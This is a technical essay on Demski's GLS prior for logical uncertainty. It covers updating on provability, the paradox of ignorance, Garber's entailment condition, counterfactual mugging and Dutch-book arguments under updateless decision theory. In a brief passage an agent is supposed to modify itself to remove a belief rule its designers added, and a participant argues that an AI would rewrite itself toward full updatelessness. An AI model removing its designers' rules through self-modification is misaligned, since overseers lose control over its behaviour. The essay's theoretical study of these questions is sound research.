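Demski also conceded that the GLS prior lacks a property called uniform coherence, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proves for the variant that draws programs. Part of this property applies when a program lists triples of sentences and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each triple is true. The probabilities that the variant computes for the three sentences must then add up to nearly 1 for all triples far enough down the list. The variant meets this requirement because a single short program prints "exactly one of these three is true" for every triple, and the variant will almost certainly draw that program early and accept its output as a whole. The GLS prior has no equivalent,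 because it draws one sentence at a time. A sentence that states a rule for all numbers is just another letter, and it does not constrain its instances until the agent learns that PA proves the connection.

For the same reason, the prior's probabilities for open conjectures are of little interest. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose μ halves the weight of a sentence for each extra symbol. If we ignore all other sentences, the conjecture is twice as likely to come up as its negation, which is one symbol longer, so it gets probability 2/3. But "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes" is also a letter whose negation is one symbol longer, so it gets 2/3 too. PA proves that the two can't both be true, yet their probabilities add up to 4/3.

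Teaching the agent more arithmetic would fix that clash, but the method of random draws has a deeper problem with statistical evidence. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), a note from a MIRI workshop, credits Christiano with noticing the problem in the original version. Suppose 10^100 sentences φ(1), φ(2) and so on have no logical connection to each other, and we condition on exactly 90% of them being true. One would expect each to get probability 0.9. Instead, the random process flips a fair coin for each φ(n) it meets until, after about 2 × 10^99 flips, it has used up its quota of false sentences and has to make all the rest true. The sentences it meets early are mostly those with short names, so φ(1) stays near 0.5, as does φ(c) for any huge number c that happens to have a short definition. The agent therefore expects the simplest cases to be false much more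 often than the rest.

The GLS version inherits this if someone writes out the statistic with propositional connectives. If the statistic is a normal sentence with quantifiers, it becomes a propositional letter, and GLS doesn't connect it to any of the φ(n).

*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* finds a related failure to learn in the variant that draws programs. Programs that learn from evidence have to make predictions, so the bad ones get eliminated. Programs that have predicted nothing so far have not been eliminated, and they keep outweighing the ones that learned. The post speculates that a similar argument applies to the original prior, but does not work it out. *Embedded Agency* takes a fairly negative view of the whole approach of putting a Bayesian prior on mathematics and updating it on whatever we prove. This does not seem to capture mathematical intuition very well unless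 we restrict the domain and craft the prior carefully.

"Computable" here means only that the program eventually stops, however long it takes. If the rarer of x and ¬x has weight 2^−50, which is not unusually small for a sentence of moderate length, the bound above gives about 5 × 10^15 draws to be 99% sure of settling x. The exact calculation must go through all sequences of that many draws. Sampling some of them at random would save most of that work, but each draw still needs a GLS test on the whole list so far, and the known methods can take time exponential in the list's length. Hahn thought the original scheme was feasible to compute if the agent limits itself to finitely many sentences, but difficult to compute quickly, and found it particularly unclear how to do even approximate Bayesian updates quickly.

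## Updating on the fact that something is provable

The GLS prior contains no information about arithmetic, so all of the agent's correct beliefs about numbers must come from updates. When a theorem prover finds a proof of x, the agent conditions on □x. Demski wanted this update to bring the rest of the agent's beliefs into line with x without a second operation.

### Partitions of truth

Demski states the requirement for a general kind of logical fact. A partition of truth is a finite set of sentences of which exactly one is true. "N is divisible by 3", "N leaves remainder 1" and "N leaves remainder 2" form a partition for any particular number N. Write ⌜σ⌝ for the sentence that exactly one member of the set σ is true. If σ is {x, y, z}, then ⌜σ⌝ is

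(x ∨ y ∨ z) ∧ ¬(x ∧ y) ∧ ¬(x ∧ z) ∧ ¬(y ∧ z).

If σ has a single member x, then ⌜σ⌝ is x. P is coherent relative to σ if the probabilities of σ's members add up to 1.

A theorem prover that outputs only partitions still covers everything that coherence with PA requires. If x is a theorem, then {x} is a partition, so P(x) = 1. If PA proves that x and y exclude each other, then {x, y, ¬(x ∨ y)} and {x ∨ y, ¬(x ∨ y)} are both provable partitions. The probabilities in each sum to 1, so P(x ∨ y) = P(x) + P(y).

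P has a naturalistic logical update if, whenever PA proves ⌜σ⌝, the probabilities conditional on □⌜σ⌝ are coherent relative to σ.

Every GLS-coherent P has this property if it gives these provability statements positive probability, as the GLS prior does. Start with a single sentence. GLS proves □x → x, so □x is exactly as probable as "x and □x". If P(□x) is positive, then

P(x | □x) = P(x ∧ □x) / P(□x) = 1.

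For a larger partition, ⌜σ⌝ takes the place of x. After conditioning on □⌜σ⌝, the agent is certain that exactly one member of σ is true. Its new probabilities are still propositionally coherent, so the members' probabilities add up to 1. Later updates can't undo this, because conditioning never moves a probability away from 1.

Updating on provability resolves the conflict over Goldbach's conjecture, where the conjecture and a rewording of its negation each had probability 2/3. PA can prove that exactly one of the two sentences is true. Once the agent conditions on the fact that this is provable, the two probabilities add up to 1, and if the prior otherwise treats the sentences alike, each drops to 1/2.

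The definition imposes no constraint when PA does not prove ⌜σ⌝, because no agent can satisfy contradictory constraints. The GLS prior is stronger than the definition requires, because it includes the reflection axiom for every sentence. If a faulty machine convinces an agent with this prior that PA proves 1 + 1 = 3, the agent will believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

No computable prior can completely avoid this kind of overreach. For a theorem x, the naturalistic update requires P(□x → x) = 1. Suppose a computable prior gave □x → x probability 1 when x is a theorem and less than 1 otherwise. A program could then confirm that a sentence is not a theorem by computing this probability ever more precisely until it was clearly below 1. Combining this program with a search for proofs would decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible.

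### Why GL is not enough

A small case shows how much difference the reflection axiom makes. Take a sentence x that translates to a letter, and consider whether x is true, whether PA proves it and whether PA refutes it. There are eight combinations:

| x | □x | □¬x | GL allows it | GLS allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | no |
| true | true | false | yes | yes |
| true | false | true | yes | no |
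| true | false | false | yes | yes |
| false | true | true | yes | no |
| false | true | false | yes | no |
| false | false | true | yes | yes |
| false | false | false | yes | yes |

Suppose the agent respects only GL and gives each of the eight combinations probability 1/8. □x is true in four of them, and x is true in two of those four, so P(x | □x) = 1/2. This equals the prior P(x), so learning that PA proves x doesn't change the agent's probability for x.

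GLS leaves only four rows, each with probability 1/4. x is true in the only row where □x is true, so P(x | □x) = 1. Learning that PA does not prove x now also changes the agent's probability for x. Three rows remain, and x is true in one of them, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The equal weights are only a convenience. In the toy run with six sentences in the draw, x also starts at 1/2 but falls to 3/11.

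Unequal weights would not solve this problem for GL. A GL-coherent agent becomes certain of x on learning □x only if it already gave probability zero to □x being true with x false, which amounts to assuming the reflection axiom for x. Any other GL-coherent agent has to condition on x itself, rather than on □x, when its theorem prover finds a proof of x. This treats its own prover differently from every other machine's prover, and Demski was trying to remove that difference.

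Demski's further objection, that GL would make the agent treat every sentence as provable or refutable, rests on the misreading of necessitation described earlier. GL allows x to be undecidable in two of the eight rows. The objection would be correct for a construction that applied necessitation to sampled sentences, adding □x to the list whenever it accepted x. The list always ends up including x or ¬x, so it would also end up including □x or □¬x. But coherence with GL doesn't require that construction, and the case against GL doesn't depend on this objection.

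### Proofs from other machines

The update is "naturalistic" because the agent treats its own theorem prover as one more thing in the world that produces evidence. For any evidence E with positive probability, a GLS-coherent P satisfies

P(x | E) ≥ P(□x | E),

because "□x and E" implies "x and E". Suppose E is a printout from somebody else's computer, and on seeing it the agent is 95% sure that PA proves x. Then it must be at least 95% sure of x. When its own prover finds the proof, the agent has no doubt about the source, so it conditions on □x and becomes certain of x. The only discount on the other computer's proof is for the chance that the computer is wrong.

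Demski takes this to solve Christiano's paradox of ignorance. MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the technical report containing the paradox, describes one of Christiano's themes as how realistic observations can be evidence about abstract mathematical facts. The machine in the paradox produces such observations. The problem was that only the weak agent could learn from the machine's reports on small cases.

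Let A be the general statement and φ(1), φ(2) and so on its cases, and suppose both agents have the same GLS-coherent prior. If the machine verifies φ(1), its run amounts to a PA proof of φ(1), so a weak agent that trusts the machine conditions on □φ(1). The powerful agent conditions on the same sentence when its own prover proves φ(1). Since they have the same prior and the same evidence, both assign A the same probability. Extra computing power gets the powerful agent the evidence sooner, and it no longer loses anything by proving a case instead of waiting for the machine.

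This makes the agents agree, but does not make either good at generalising. A is a quantified sentence, so in the prior it is just a letter with no connection to φ(1). In the simplest version, A and φ(1) are independent with probability 1/2 each, and news of a proof only rules out the combinations it contradicts. When the agent learns that A implies φ(1), it rules out the combination of A true and φ(1) false, and A drops to 1/3. When it then learns φ(1), A goes back up to 1/2. This rise only reverses the earlier drop, although it looks like a case supporting a generalisation. If the agent learns φ(1) first, A stays at 1/2 throughout, since a proof of φ(1) is already a proof that A implies φ(1).

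For small cases to support A overall, the prior must give φ(1) a higher probability if A is true, before any updating on proofs. No axiom of GLS requires this. So the solution addresses the part of the paradox about where a proof comes from, but leaves open whether the small cases were good evidence.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values*, disputes that there was a paradox to solve, arguing that the powerful agent is right to give the small cases less weight. It knows other reasons why they hold, so they give less support to the general statement as an explanation. If the weak agent learned those reasons, it should lower its probability for A too.

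One reply under the post accepts this only if the other reasons share something that does not extend to larger numbers. If each case has its own unrelated explanation, a long run of true cases starts to look like a coincidence, and A should become more probable. Another reply adds that in Christiano's example the "other reasons" are just direct computations of the cases, and nobody selected the cases to mislead.

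The discussion also contains a more technical observation, which I think is the most useful one for GLS-coherence.

An ignorant prior and a prior that is already certain of φ(1) and φ(2) can give A the same probability. Conditioning the first prior on the two cases does not produce the second, because it also raises the probability of A. Conditioning the second prior on them changes nothing, so its probability for A given the two cases is lower than the first prior's. With a naturalistic update, an agent can become certain of φ(1) only by conditioning on its provability, so a more powerful agent with the same ignorant prior never becomes certain of both cases without also raising the probability of A.

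### Certainty about PA and Löb's theorem

The agent can be certain of □x → x for every x without conflicting with Löb's theorem, as long as it does not count its own certainties as theorems of PA. If it did, it would be certain of □(□x → x) for every x, and Löb's axiom would then make it certain of □x for every x, including ⊥. Conditioning can make the agent certain of x because of □x, but it never makes the agent certain of □x merely because it is certain of x.

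The same distinction limits which machines the agent trusts. Suppose another machine proves y from PA plus the axiom ¬□⊥ ("PA is consistent"). That proof does not show □y, so the agent can't condition on □y. It can instead condition on □(¬□⊥ → y), because the machine's proof can be turned into a PA proof that y follows from PA's consistency. The agent then becomes certain of ¬□⊥ → y, and since it was already certain of ¬□⊥, it becomes certain of y. Demski points out that the agent doesn't need to trust another machine's claim that a formula is a theorem of GLS, since it can run the decision procedure itself.

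### Proof searches that fail

A long search that finds no proof of x should also make x somewhat less likely. The agent can't get this update from ¬□x, because no finite search establishes that x has no proof at all. Demski therefore uses □ₙx, the statement that x has a proof of length at most n. Only finitely many candidate proofs are that short, so if the agent checks them all and none proves x, PA proves ¬□ₙx.

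The agent's probability for x before the search should equal the average of its probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(x) = P(x | □ₙx) P(□ₙx) + P(x | ¬□ₙx) P(¬□ₙx).

This is conservation of expected evidence, and it follows from propositional coherence alone. It has consequences for failed searches only if successful ones have the right effect. If P(x | □ₙx) = 1, rearranging gives

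P(x | ¬□ₙx) = (P(x) − P(□ₙx)) / (1 − P(□ₙx)).

If P(x) = 1/2 and a search for a proof of x has a 1/10 chance of success, a failed search lowers P(x) to 4/9. If the agent also searches for a refutation of x, with the same chance of success, and both searches fail, P(x) stays at 1/2. The probability that x is undecidable rises from 1/2 to 5/8 if the agent starts with equal weights on the four GLS rows.

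The GLS prior does not guarantee that P(x | □ₙx) = 1. The translation into modal formulas keeps only the unbounded provability predicate, so □ₙx becomes a propositional letter with no connection to x, and a failed search for a proof may not change the probability of x. Demski suggested adding the axiom □ₙx → □x for every x and n, which together with reflection would give □ₙx → x. He did not prove that the result is well defined and computable, and he noted that the decidability of GLS is not enough to show this.

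For the axiom as Demski states it, the missing argument appears to be short. Each test in the construction concerns a finite list of sentences, in which only finitely many statements of the form □ₙx occur, counting those nested inside others. If we treat every other such statement as false, the new axioms for those statements hold trivially, so the test needs only finitely many of the new axioms and still finishes. The agent would need more than this to handle bounded proofs sensibly. For example, it should know that a proof of length at most n is also a proof of length at most n + 1. Length is also a crude way to describe a search, as he acknowledges, and a finer description would need its own axioms.

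### Garber's condition on entailment

Philosophers of science had arrived at a similar idea through the problem of old evidence, which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised against Bayesian accounts of science. If the evidence e already has probability 1, conditioning on it changes nothing, so it is hard to see how e could support a new hypothesis h. Yet in 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century.

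*Problem of old evidence*, a page on the forum LessWrong, treats the paradox of ignorance as a variant in which the old evidence is built into the prior. The usual Bayesian answer is to judge every hypothesis as though it had been considered before any evidence came in. An agent whose prior already includes the small cases can't do this, because it has no earlier state to judge from. An agent with the GLS prior can, since every case is uncertain under that prior until the agent conditions on a proof.

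Daniel Garber's answer was that Einstein had learned that h entails e. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber 1983) compares two ways of updating on such a discovery. In the first, the agent changes its beliefs so that P(e | h) = 1 and then restores coherence, much like the non-Bayesian second update that worried Demski. Garber objects that this rule allows P(h) to rise, fall or stay the same, that it treats logical and empirical learning differently, and that it has no effect when P(e) is already 1. He prefers the second, which is to condition on the sentence "h entails e".

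That sentence needs a probability between 0 and 1, so Garber treats it as an atomic sentence whose internal structure the probabilities ignore. Demski's translation does the same to equations and quantified sentences. Write A ⇒ B for "A entails B". To give the new sentences some of their intended meaning, Garber requires

P(A ∧ B ∧ (A ⇒ B)) = P(A ∧ (A ⇒ B)).

An agent that is certain of A and of A ⇒ B must be certain of B, which is a probabilistic version of modus ponens. Garber proves that an agent can meet this condition and still be uncertain about almost every entailment. He also gives an example in which P(e) = 1, h and h ⇒ e each have probability 0.4, and the probability that both are true is 0.3. Learning that h entails e then raises the probability of h from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

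If we read A ⇒ B as □(A → B), every GLS-coherent P satisfies Garber's condition, because □(A → B) → (A → B) is an instance of the reflection axiom. Conversely, if A is a tautology, A ⇒ B amounts to □B and the condition becomes P(B ∧ □B) = P(□B), which is the naturalistic update for a single sentence. Garber's condition is therefore the reflection axiom without the rest of GLS.

The rest of GLS does add something. Garber lists five further properties that his condition does not guarantee, and GLS supplies three of them:

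- If A entails B and A entails C, then A entails "B and C", and the reverse.
- The agent is certain of every entailment that holds by propositional logic.
- If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C.

The remaining two are false when entailment means provability in PA. One gives A ⇒ B probability zero whenever A and B contradict each other, but if PA refutes A, it proves that A implies everything. Under the other, A entails "B or C" only if it entails B or entails C, but PA proves "x or ¬x" for an undecidable x without proving either. Garber's language also has no sentences about entailments between entailments, though he thought it might need them. GLS allows boxes inside boxes, and Löb's theorem becomes relevant only for these nested boxes.

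The two proposals differ on old evidence in mathematics. If the agent knows e because PA proves it, then P(□e) = 1. Any proof of e also gives a proof of h → e, so P(□(h → e)) = 1 too, and learning □(h → e) can't raise the probability of h. Garber's solution works for Mercury's orbit because astronomers knew the orbit from observation. If a conjecture turns out to fit numbers somebody has already calculated, a GLS-coherent agent would need to condition on some other sentence, such as one about how the conjecture yields the numbers.

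Even when there is something to learn, conditioning on an entailment need not raise the probability of the hypothesis. Garber shows that learning h ⇒ e raises the probability of h exactly when the agent thought the entailment more likely if h is true than if it is false, but he could find no illuminating general account of when that expectation is reasonable. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber style?*, argues that approaches of this kind cannot solve the problem of old evidence, and that a standard Bayesian solution is available without them. If he is right, that would undercut Garber's explanation of Einstein's confidence, but Demski would still have reason to want probabilities for □x, because an agent with limited computing power doesn't know what PA proves.

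## The argument that an agent should plan ahead for proofs

Conditioning on □x is one way to take in a proof of x. A non-Bayesian second update would also do the job, and Demski's reason for preferring conditioning comes from decision theory. He never numbered the steps, but his posts from early 2016 contain this argument:

1. An agent should choose its policy for using proofs before it has them.
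2. The agent's present and future selves agree on plans only if the future self's beliefs equal the present self's beliefs conditional on what the future self learns.
3. What the future self learns from a proof of x is □x.
4. The future self will be certain of x once it has a proof, so the prior should satisfy P(x | □x) = 1.

Every GLS-coherent prior that gives □x positive probability meets the condition in step 4. Premise 3 depends on how a particular agent is built. Premises 1 and 2 are general claims about planning, and Demski gave up premise 2 within months.

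### A mugging that depends on a digit of π

Premise 1 comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen under its earlier beliefs, whatever it has learned since. The usual test case is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people almost perfectly and does not lie, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gets you nothing, yet before the toss you would have wanted to be someone who pays.

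*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin with a decimal digit of π. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* uses a later version by Vladimir Slepnev, in which the millionth binary digit decides. If it is 0, Omega asks for $100. If it is 1, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. An agent that has not computed the digit, and gives each value probability 1/2, values the policy of paying at

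1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950.

It values the policy of refusing at $0. An agent that has computed that the digit is 0 values paying at −$100, so it refuses.

An agent that does not yet know the digit, and expects to refuse to pay after computing it, would therefore pay up to $4,950 to prevent the computation. Being updateless about observations leads a UDT agent to pay when the outcome depends on a coin, but the agent will still refuse when it depends on a digit if it keeps proving theorems and judges policies only by the worlds consistent with those theorems.

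Slepnev argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) that an agent willing to bet on digits at all is committed to paying. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face the mugging in its place. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI keeps the winnings. The only thing that matters about the program is whether it pays when asked. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 on one value of the digit and loses $100 on the other. If the AI gives the two values even chances, it takes the bet and writes a program that pays. If the AI itself would refuse in the program's position, it has a reason to replace itself with a different kind of agent. Decision theorists call an agent reflectively consistent when it has no such reason.

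Slepnev found the conclusion startling. To a program that has computed the digit, Omega seems to be demanding money because 2 + 2 = 4. Should an AI keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, and accept bargains that help its copies there?

The problem also may not make sense. When the digit is 1, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if it were 0. The coin could have landed the other way, but an agent that checks the digit for itself could not have found a 0. In the 2009 post, Omega replaces the part of the agent's program that computes the digit with the wrong answer, then runs the result. A commenter on the post objects that the outcome depends on how Omega edits the program, so there is no objective fact about what the agent "would have done". An agent that knew Omega's methods might want to rewrite itself to suit them, and then no decision procedure would be reflectively consistent.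 The commenter accepts that the question has an objective answer if the agent is merely told the digit, because Omega can run the agent's program on that input.

The problem can also be set up without any impossible case. Suppose nobody can compute the digit yet, and Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $1 if the digit turns out to be odd. Later, everyone can compute it. If the digit is even, Omega gives the agent $10 with probability q. If it is odd, the agent may pay $1 or refuse. An agent that Omega correctly expects to pay values its policy in advance at 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $1 = $4.50, while one that Omega correctly expects to refuse gets nothing. Omega needs only an ordinary conditional probability, formed while the digit is still unknown, so I don't think doubts about Omega's editing are enough to dismiss premise 1.

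### Bets that nobody can enforce

In Demski's own example, which involves less exotic behaviour, Sandy and Omega bet on digits of π so far out that not even Omega can guess them better than chance. Omega offers Sandy good odds. She gets, say, $12 if she wins and owes $10 if she loses, so each bet is worth $1 to her on average. Nobody can make her pay, but Omega can predict whether she will, and it can do so before running the long computation that settles the bet. If it predicts that she won't pay, it doesn't offer the bet.

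Sandy is updateless about observations, so she would pay after losing a bet on a coin. But when she loses a bet on a digit, she learns from the computation that she could not have won. She drops the winning case from her calculation, finds that paying is worth −$10, and keeps her money. Omega foresees this and never bets with her.

Demski himself raised two objections to the example. First, he had not specified Sandy's decision procedure, so she might not refuse. Second, Omega needs its own view of what she would do in each case, and the example may just force that view on her. The second objection seems weaker here than in the mugging, because Sandy really would lose about half of her bets, so Omega only has to predict how she behaves when she has lost.

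The trouble arises because Sandy changes the probabilities by which she judges policies. If she froze them early, she would never learn even simple tautologies. Demski's solution was to freeze the prior but let the policy depend on proofs, just as an updateless agent's policy depends on observations. The agent decides in advance how to respond to each possible output of its theorem prover. This is premise 1, and it requires a prior that assigns probabilities to those outputs.

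His first such prior crudely treated every check for contradictions as a random event. Any set of sentences had a 1/4 chance of being found inconsistent at the first step, 1/8 at the second, and so on, for a total of 1/2. The GLS prior replaces these arbitrary chances with probabilities for □x, which the reflection axiom relates to x.

That tie matters because an updateless agent uses conditional probabilities to plan. In a world that nobody else simulates or makes predictions about, the best plan for the case where PA proves x is whatever looks best under P(· | □x), so the agent acts much as if it had updated. If P(x | □x) were only 1/2, the plan for that case would treat x as 50% likely even though the agent had a proof. The agent's designers could add a rule that makes it believe x whenever it finds a proof, but Demski, replying to Slepnev under *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, answered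 that an updateless agent would not endorse the rule. The agent would judge by its prior that its future self's proofs are untrustworthy, so it would modify itself to remove the rule.

### How much arithmetic the prior should contain

How early an agent should choose its policy depends on the problem, and *Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two types. In the first, following an earlier policy benefits the agent that follows it. For example, a predictor with less computing power than the agent fills a box with money only if it can tell that the agent will leave a second, smaller prize alone. The agent could calculate what the predictor did and then take both, but a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. Committing to leave the smaller prize therefore makes the agent richer in its actual situation, whatever its prior. In the second type, which includes counterfactual mugging,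 the agent that pays gets nothing and the benefit goes to a possible version of itself that it no longer believes is real, so whether paying is worthwhile depends entirely on the prior.

With a mathematical fact in place of a coin, the right prior is hard to pin down. The post's discussion suggests a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime, and asks how many tests for primality the agent should apply before it fixes its policy. Some figures show how much depends on this. Let Omega pay $10,000 if the number is prime and ask for $100 if it is not. Paying is a good policy if the probability p of a prime satisfies

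$10,000 × p > $100 × (1 − p),

which means p > 1/101, or about 0.99%. About one in 230 numbers of a hundred digits is prime:

| What the agent has checked | Probability of a prime | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43% | refuse |
| The number is odd | 0.87% | refuse |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.30% | pay |
| It is divisible by 7 | 0 | refuse |

Each line is a reasonable state of partial knowledge, and nothing about the problem picks out one of them as the prior.

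One participant in the discussion insists that reflective consistency settles the matter. An agent that can modify itself today into one that pays tomorrow should do so. An AI will therefore not keep any theory short of full updatelessness for long. The reply is that full updatelessness may be impossible to combine with logical uncertainty. We want the agent to know too little to refuse but enough to understand the problem, and it may not be possible to separate the two kinds of knowledge cleanly. An agent that fixes its policy after very little thought could be stuck with a terrible one.

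Demski still treats this as an unresolved drawback. His *coherent care* (2026) defends updatelessness by judging decision procedures as an engineer judges designs. We put each procedure into a decision problem and compare average results, rather than asking what to advise someone who has already seen the evidence. By this standard, agents that accept counterfactual mugging do better. But UDT supplies an optimal procedure for each problem only when it is given the right prior for that problem, and Demski says that which mathematical truths to build into the prior is one of the main questions for UDT's adherents. Theories that judge each action by the agent's current beliefs do not need this extra information.

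The engineering test is also less decisive for digits than for coins, because repeated coin tosses give an average over heads and tails, while the millionth digit of π is the same every time. If Omega picks a different digit on each occasion, the choice of digit serves the same purpose as the coin toss, as noted in the 2009 post. If the digit is always the same, the average has to come from a prior that leaves the digit uncertain, and a critic of premise 1 will ask why anyone who knows the digit should care about that prior.

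### Updating on computations but not on observations

The main alternative to premise 1 is for an agent to be updateless about observations but update freely on its own calculations. Such an agent pays when Omega tosses a coin, but refuses when Omega uses a digit that the agent has computed.

An agent that updates on its calculations has the advantage of never having a reason to avoid thinking. Agents that choose policies from an ignorant prior may rush to commit themselves in a negotiation before working out what the other side will do, and two such agents can end up with incompatible commitments. An agent that updates can think the negotiation through first. It loses money in a logical mugging, but these may be rare, and if it sees one coming, it can sign a contract to pay or build a successor that will.

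One opposing reply is that bargaining may often have the same structure as a mugging. Another is that the agent has to choose its commitment at some point. A commitment made early may be a bad one, but by the time the agent has thought long enough to choose well, it may already know too much to want the commitment.

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) mostly favors updating on arguments. It tries to formalize functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as though it were fixing the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. The agent never updates its probabilities on observations, because if it chose for all of its copies and also raised its probability for worlds with many copies, it would count those copies twice. It does update to some extent on logical arguments, though the post also allows some logical updatelessness. The agent therefore does not pay in logical counterfactual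 mugging unless someone adds a separate commitment to pay.

The post concedes that this requires an "arbitrary and ugly" boundary between evaluating an argument internally and reading the answer from an external calculator. Demski designed the naturalistic update to avoid this boundary. An agent with the GLS prior treats both sources as evidence about what PA proves, and under premise 1 it plans for both in the same way. If we accept the boundary, premise 1 no longer covers the agent's own proofs, and the argument doesn't rule out a special non-Bayesian update for them.

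Results on whether updateless agents would want to change themselves do not yet settle the issue. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some versions of UDT "tile", meaning that such agents keep their properties over time. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the central theorem is that a UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent already knows every digit of π, so the theorem does not apply to the cases that motivate premise 1. The same document claims a version of the theorem with a weaker assumption about the agent's mathematical beliefs.

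I think Slepnev's argument gives decent support to a limited form of premise 1. An agent that expects to face bets like Sandy's should arrange in advance to pay its losses. It doesn't follow that an agent must judge everything it does by an ignorant prior, because nobody has said how ignorant that prior should be.

### Dutch books for logical beliefs

Betting arguments are another way to get from planning to conditioning. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee the agent a loss, even though each is acceptable at the agent's own probabilities. Before he had the GLS prior, Demski looked for Dutch books against agents with incoherent beliefs about mathematics.

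Take an agent that gives probability 0.3 to x, 0.3 to ¬x and 1 to "x or ¬x". It will buy or sell tickets on these sentences at $30, $30 and $100, where a winning ticket pays $100. A bookmaker sells it the ticket on "x or ¬x" for $100 and buys the other two from it for $60 in total. If a proof settles x, one of the bookmaker's two tickets pays $100, which covers the payout on the ticket the bookmaker sold. The bookmaker keeps the remaining $40.

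But x may be undecidable. PA still proves "x or ¬x", so the bookmaker pays out $100 immediately, while its own tickets never pay anything. It has lost $60. Demski takes this point from *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Brian Weatherson. The opposite trade still works. If the agent's prices for x and ¬x add up to more than $100, the bookmaker sells it both and buys "x or ¬x", and it never has to pay out more than it receives. For sentences x and y that exclude each other, the betting argument therefore supports only

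P(x) + P(y) ≤ P(x ∨ y).

GLS-coherence requires the two sides to be equal. Weatherson keeps the equality but replaces classical logic with intuitionistic logic, in which "x or ¬x" is not a law. His Dutch book argument assumes that agents know all the consequences of that logic, so it would not help an agent with limited computing power either.

In his second argument, Demski assumed that the agent's beliefs at any time depend on the results its theorem prover has returned so far, and that its language contains sentences describing those results. He concluded that when the prover returns a new result, described by a sentence G, the agent's new probability for any sentence y should be its old conditional probability P(y | G).

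To see why, suppose P(G) = 1/2 and P(y | G) = 0.6, but everyone knows that the agent will lower y to 0.4 when the prover reports G. The bookmaker sells it two tickets:

- one on y for $60, paying $100 if y is true, with a full refund if G turns out to be false,
- one on G for $10, paying $20 if G is true.

If G is false, the bookmaker refunds the $60 and keeps $10. If G is true, the bookmaker pays $20 on the second ticket and buys back the first at the agent's new price of $40. It has taken in $70 and paid out $60, so it again keeps $10.

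For beliefs at a single time, Demski had required the bookmaker to be as ignorant of logic as the agent, since anyone who knows more mathematics can win money from someone who knows less. In the second argument, the bookmaker also sees the prover's results and uses them to settle bets on sentences like G. Demski admitted that he had no justification for giving the bookmaker this extra knowledge, except that it makes the argument work and that the resulting constraint seemed possible to satisfy. He had not yet found a prior that satisfied it. The later GLS prior does, with □x in place of the sentences about the prover.

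The bookmaker also needs to know in advance how the agent will react to G. It sells the first ticket only because it expects to buy the ticket back at a lower price. If the agent's probability for y might go up instead, the bookmaker has no guaranteed profit. This also matters for premise 2, because an agent with limited computing power often cannot predict its own reactions.

### Endorsing future beliefs and endorsing future plans

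Demski's retraction of premise 2 depends on a distinction between two meanings of "endorse". Let b be some evidence the agent might see, and let P_b be its beliefs after seeing b, whether or not it reaches them by conditioning.

- **Bayes-endorsement:** P_b(y) = P(y | b) for every sentence y. The future self believes what the present self believes conditional on the same evidence.
- **Plan-endorsement:** the plan with the highest expected utility by P_b also has the highest expected utility by the present P, given that the future beliefs are P_b.
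- **Strong plan-endorsement:** P(y | the future beliefs are f) = f(y), for every sentence y and every f the agent might end up with. The present self would adopt the future self's probabilities if it knew what they were.

The third condition implies the second. If the present self's probabilities become f when it learns that the future beliefs are f, then both selves use f to evaluate every plan, so they choose the same plan.

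Premise 2 requires Bayes-endorsement. Demski had thought the connection was almost trivial, since two selves with different probabilities on the same evidence ought to disagree about some plan. In June 2016 he pointed out that this argument ignores what the future self does after it sees the evidence.

Suppose the agent may learn that PA proves x, and that this bears on another sentence y. After learning it, the future self will calculate further, and it will end up giving y either 0.9 or 0.2. The present self considers the two outcomes equally likely and cannot predict which will occur. Its own probability is

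P(y | □x) = 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.55.

The future self will never hold 0.55, so Bayes-endorsement fails, but the present self still has good reason to trust it. Suppose a ticket costs $50 and pays $100 if y is true. If the present self had to decide now whether to buy after a proof of x, it would buy, with an expected gain of $5. If it leaves the choice to the future self, that self buys at 0.9, for an expected gain of $40, and declines at 0.2, for an average gain of $20. An agent that forced its future self to stay at 0.55 so that the two agreed would lower its expected gain by $15.

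A Bayesian can reply that the future self's evidence includes the result of its further calculation as well as the proof, and that the present self's probability for y given both should be 0.9 or 0.2. This is right, but it changes the premise that the prior only needs to respond well to □x. The prior would also need sensible conditional probabilities for the results of all the calculations the future self might perform, including ones the present self cannot anticipate in any detail.

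When the reaction is predictable, the two kinds of endorsement come back together. If the agent is sure that b will lead to exactly the beliefs P_b, then strong plan-endorsement implies P(y | b) = P_b(y). (This also needs the future self to be certain that it saw b. Otherwise different evidence could lead to the same beliefs, and the present self would be averaging over it.)

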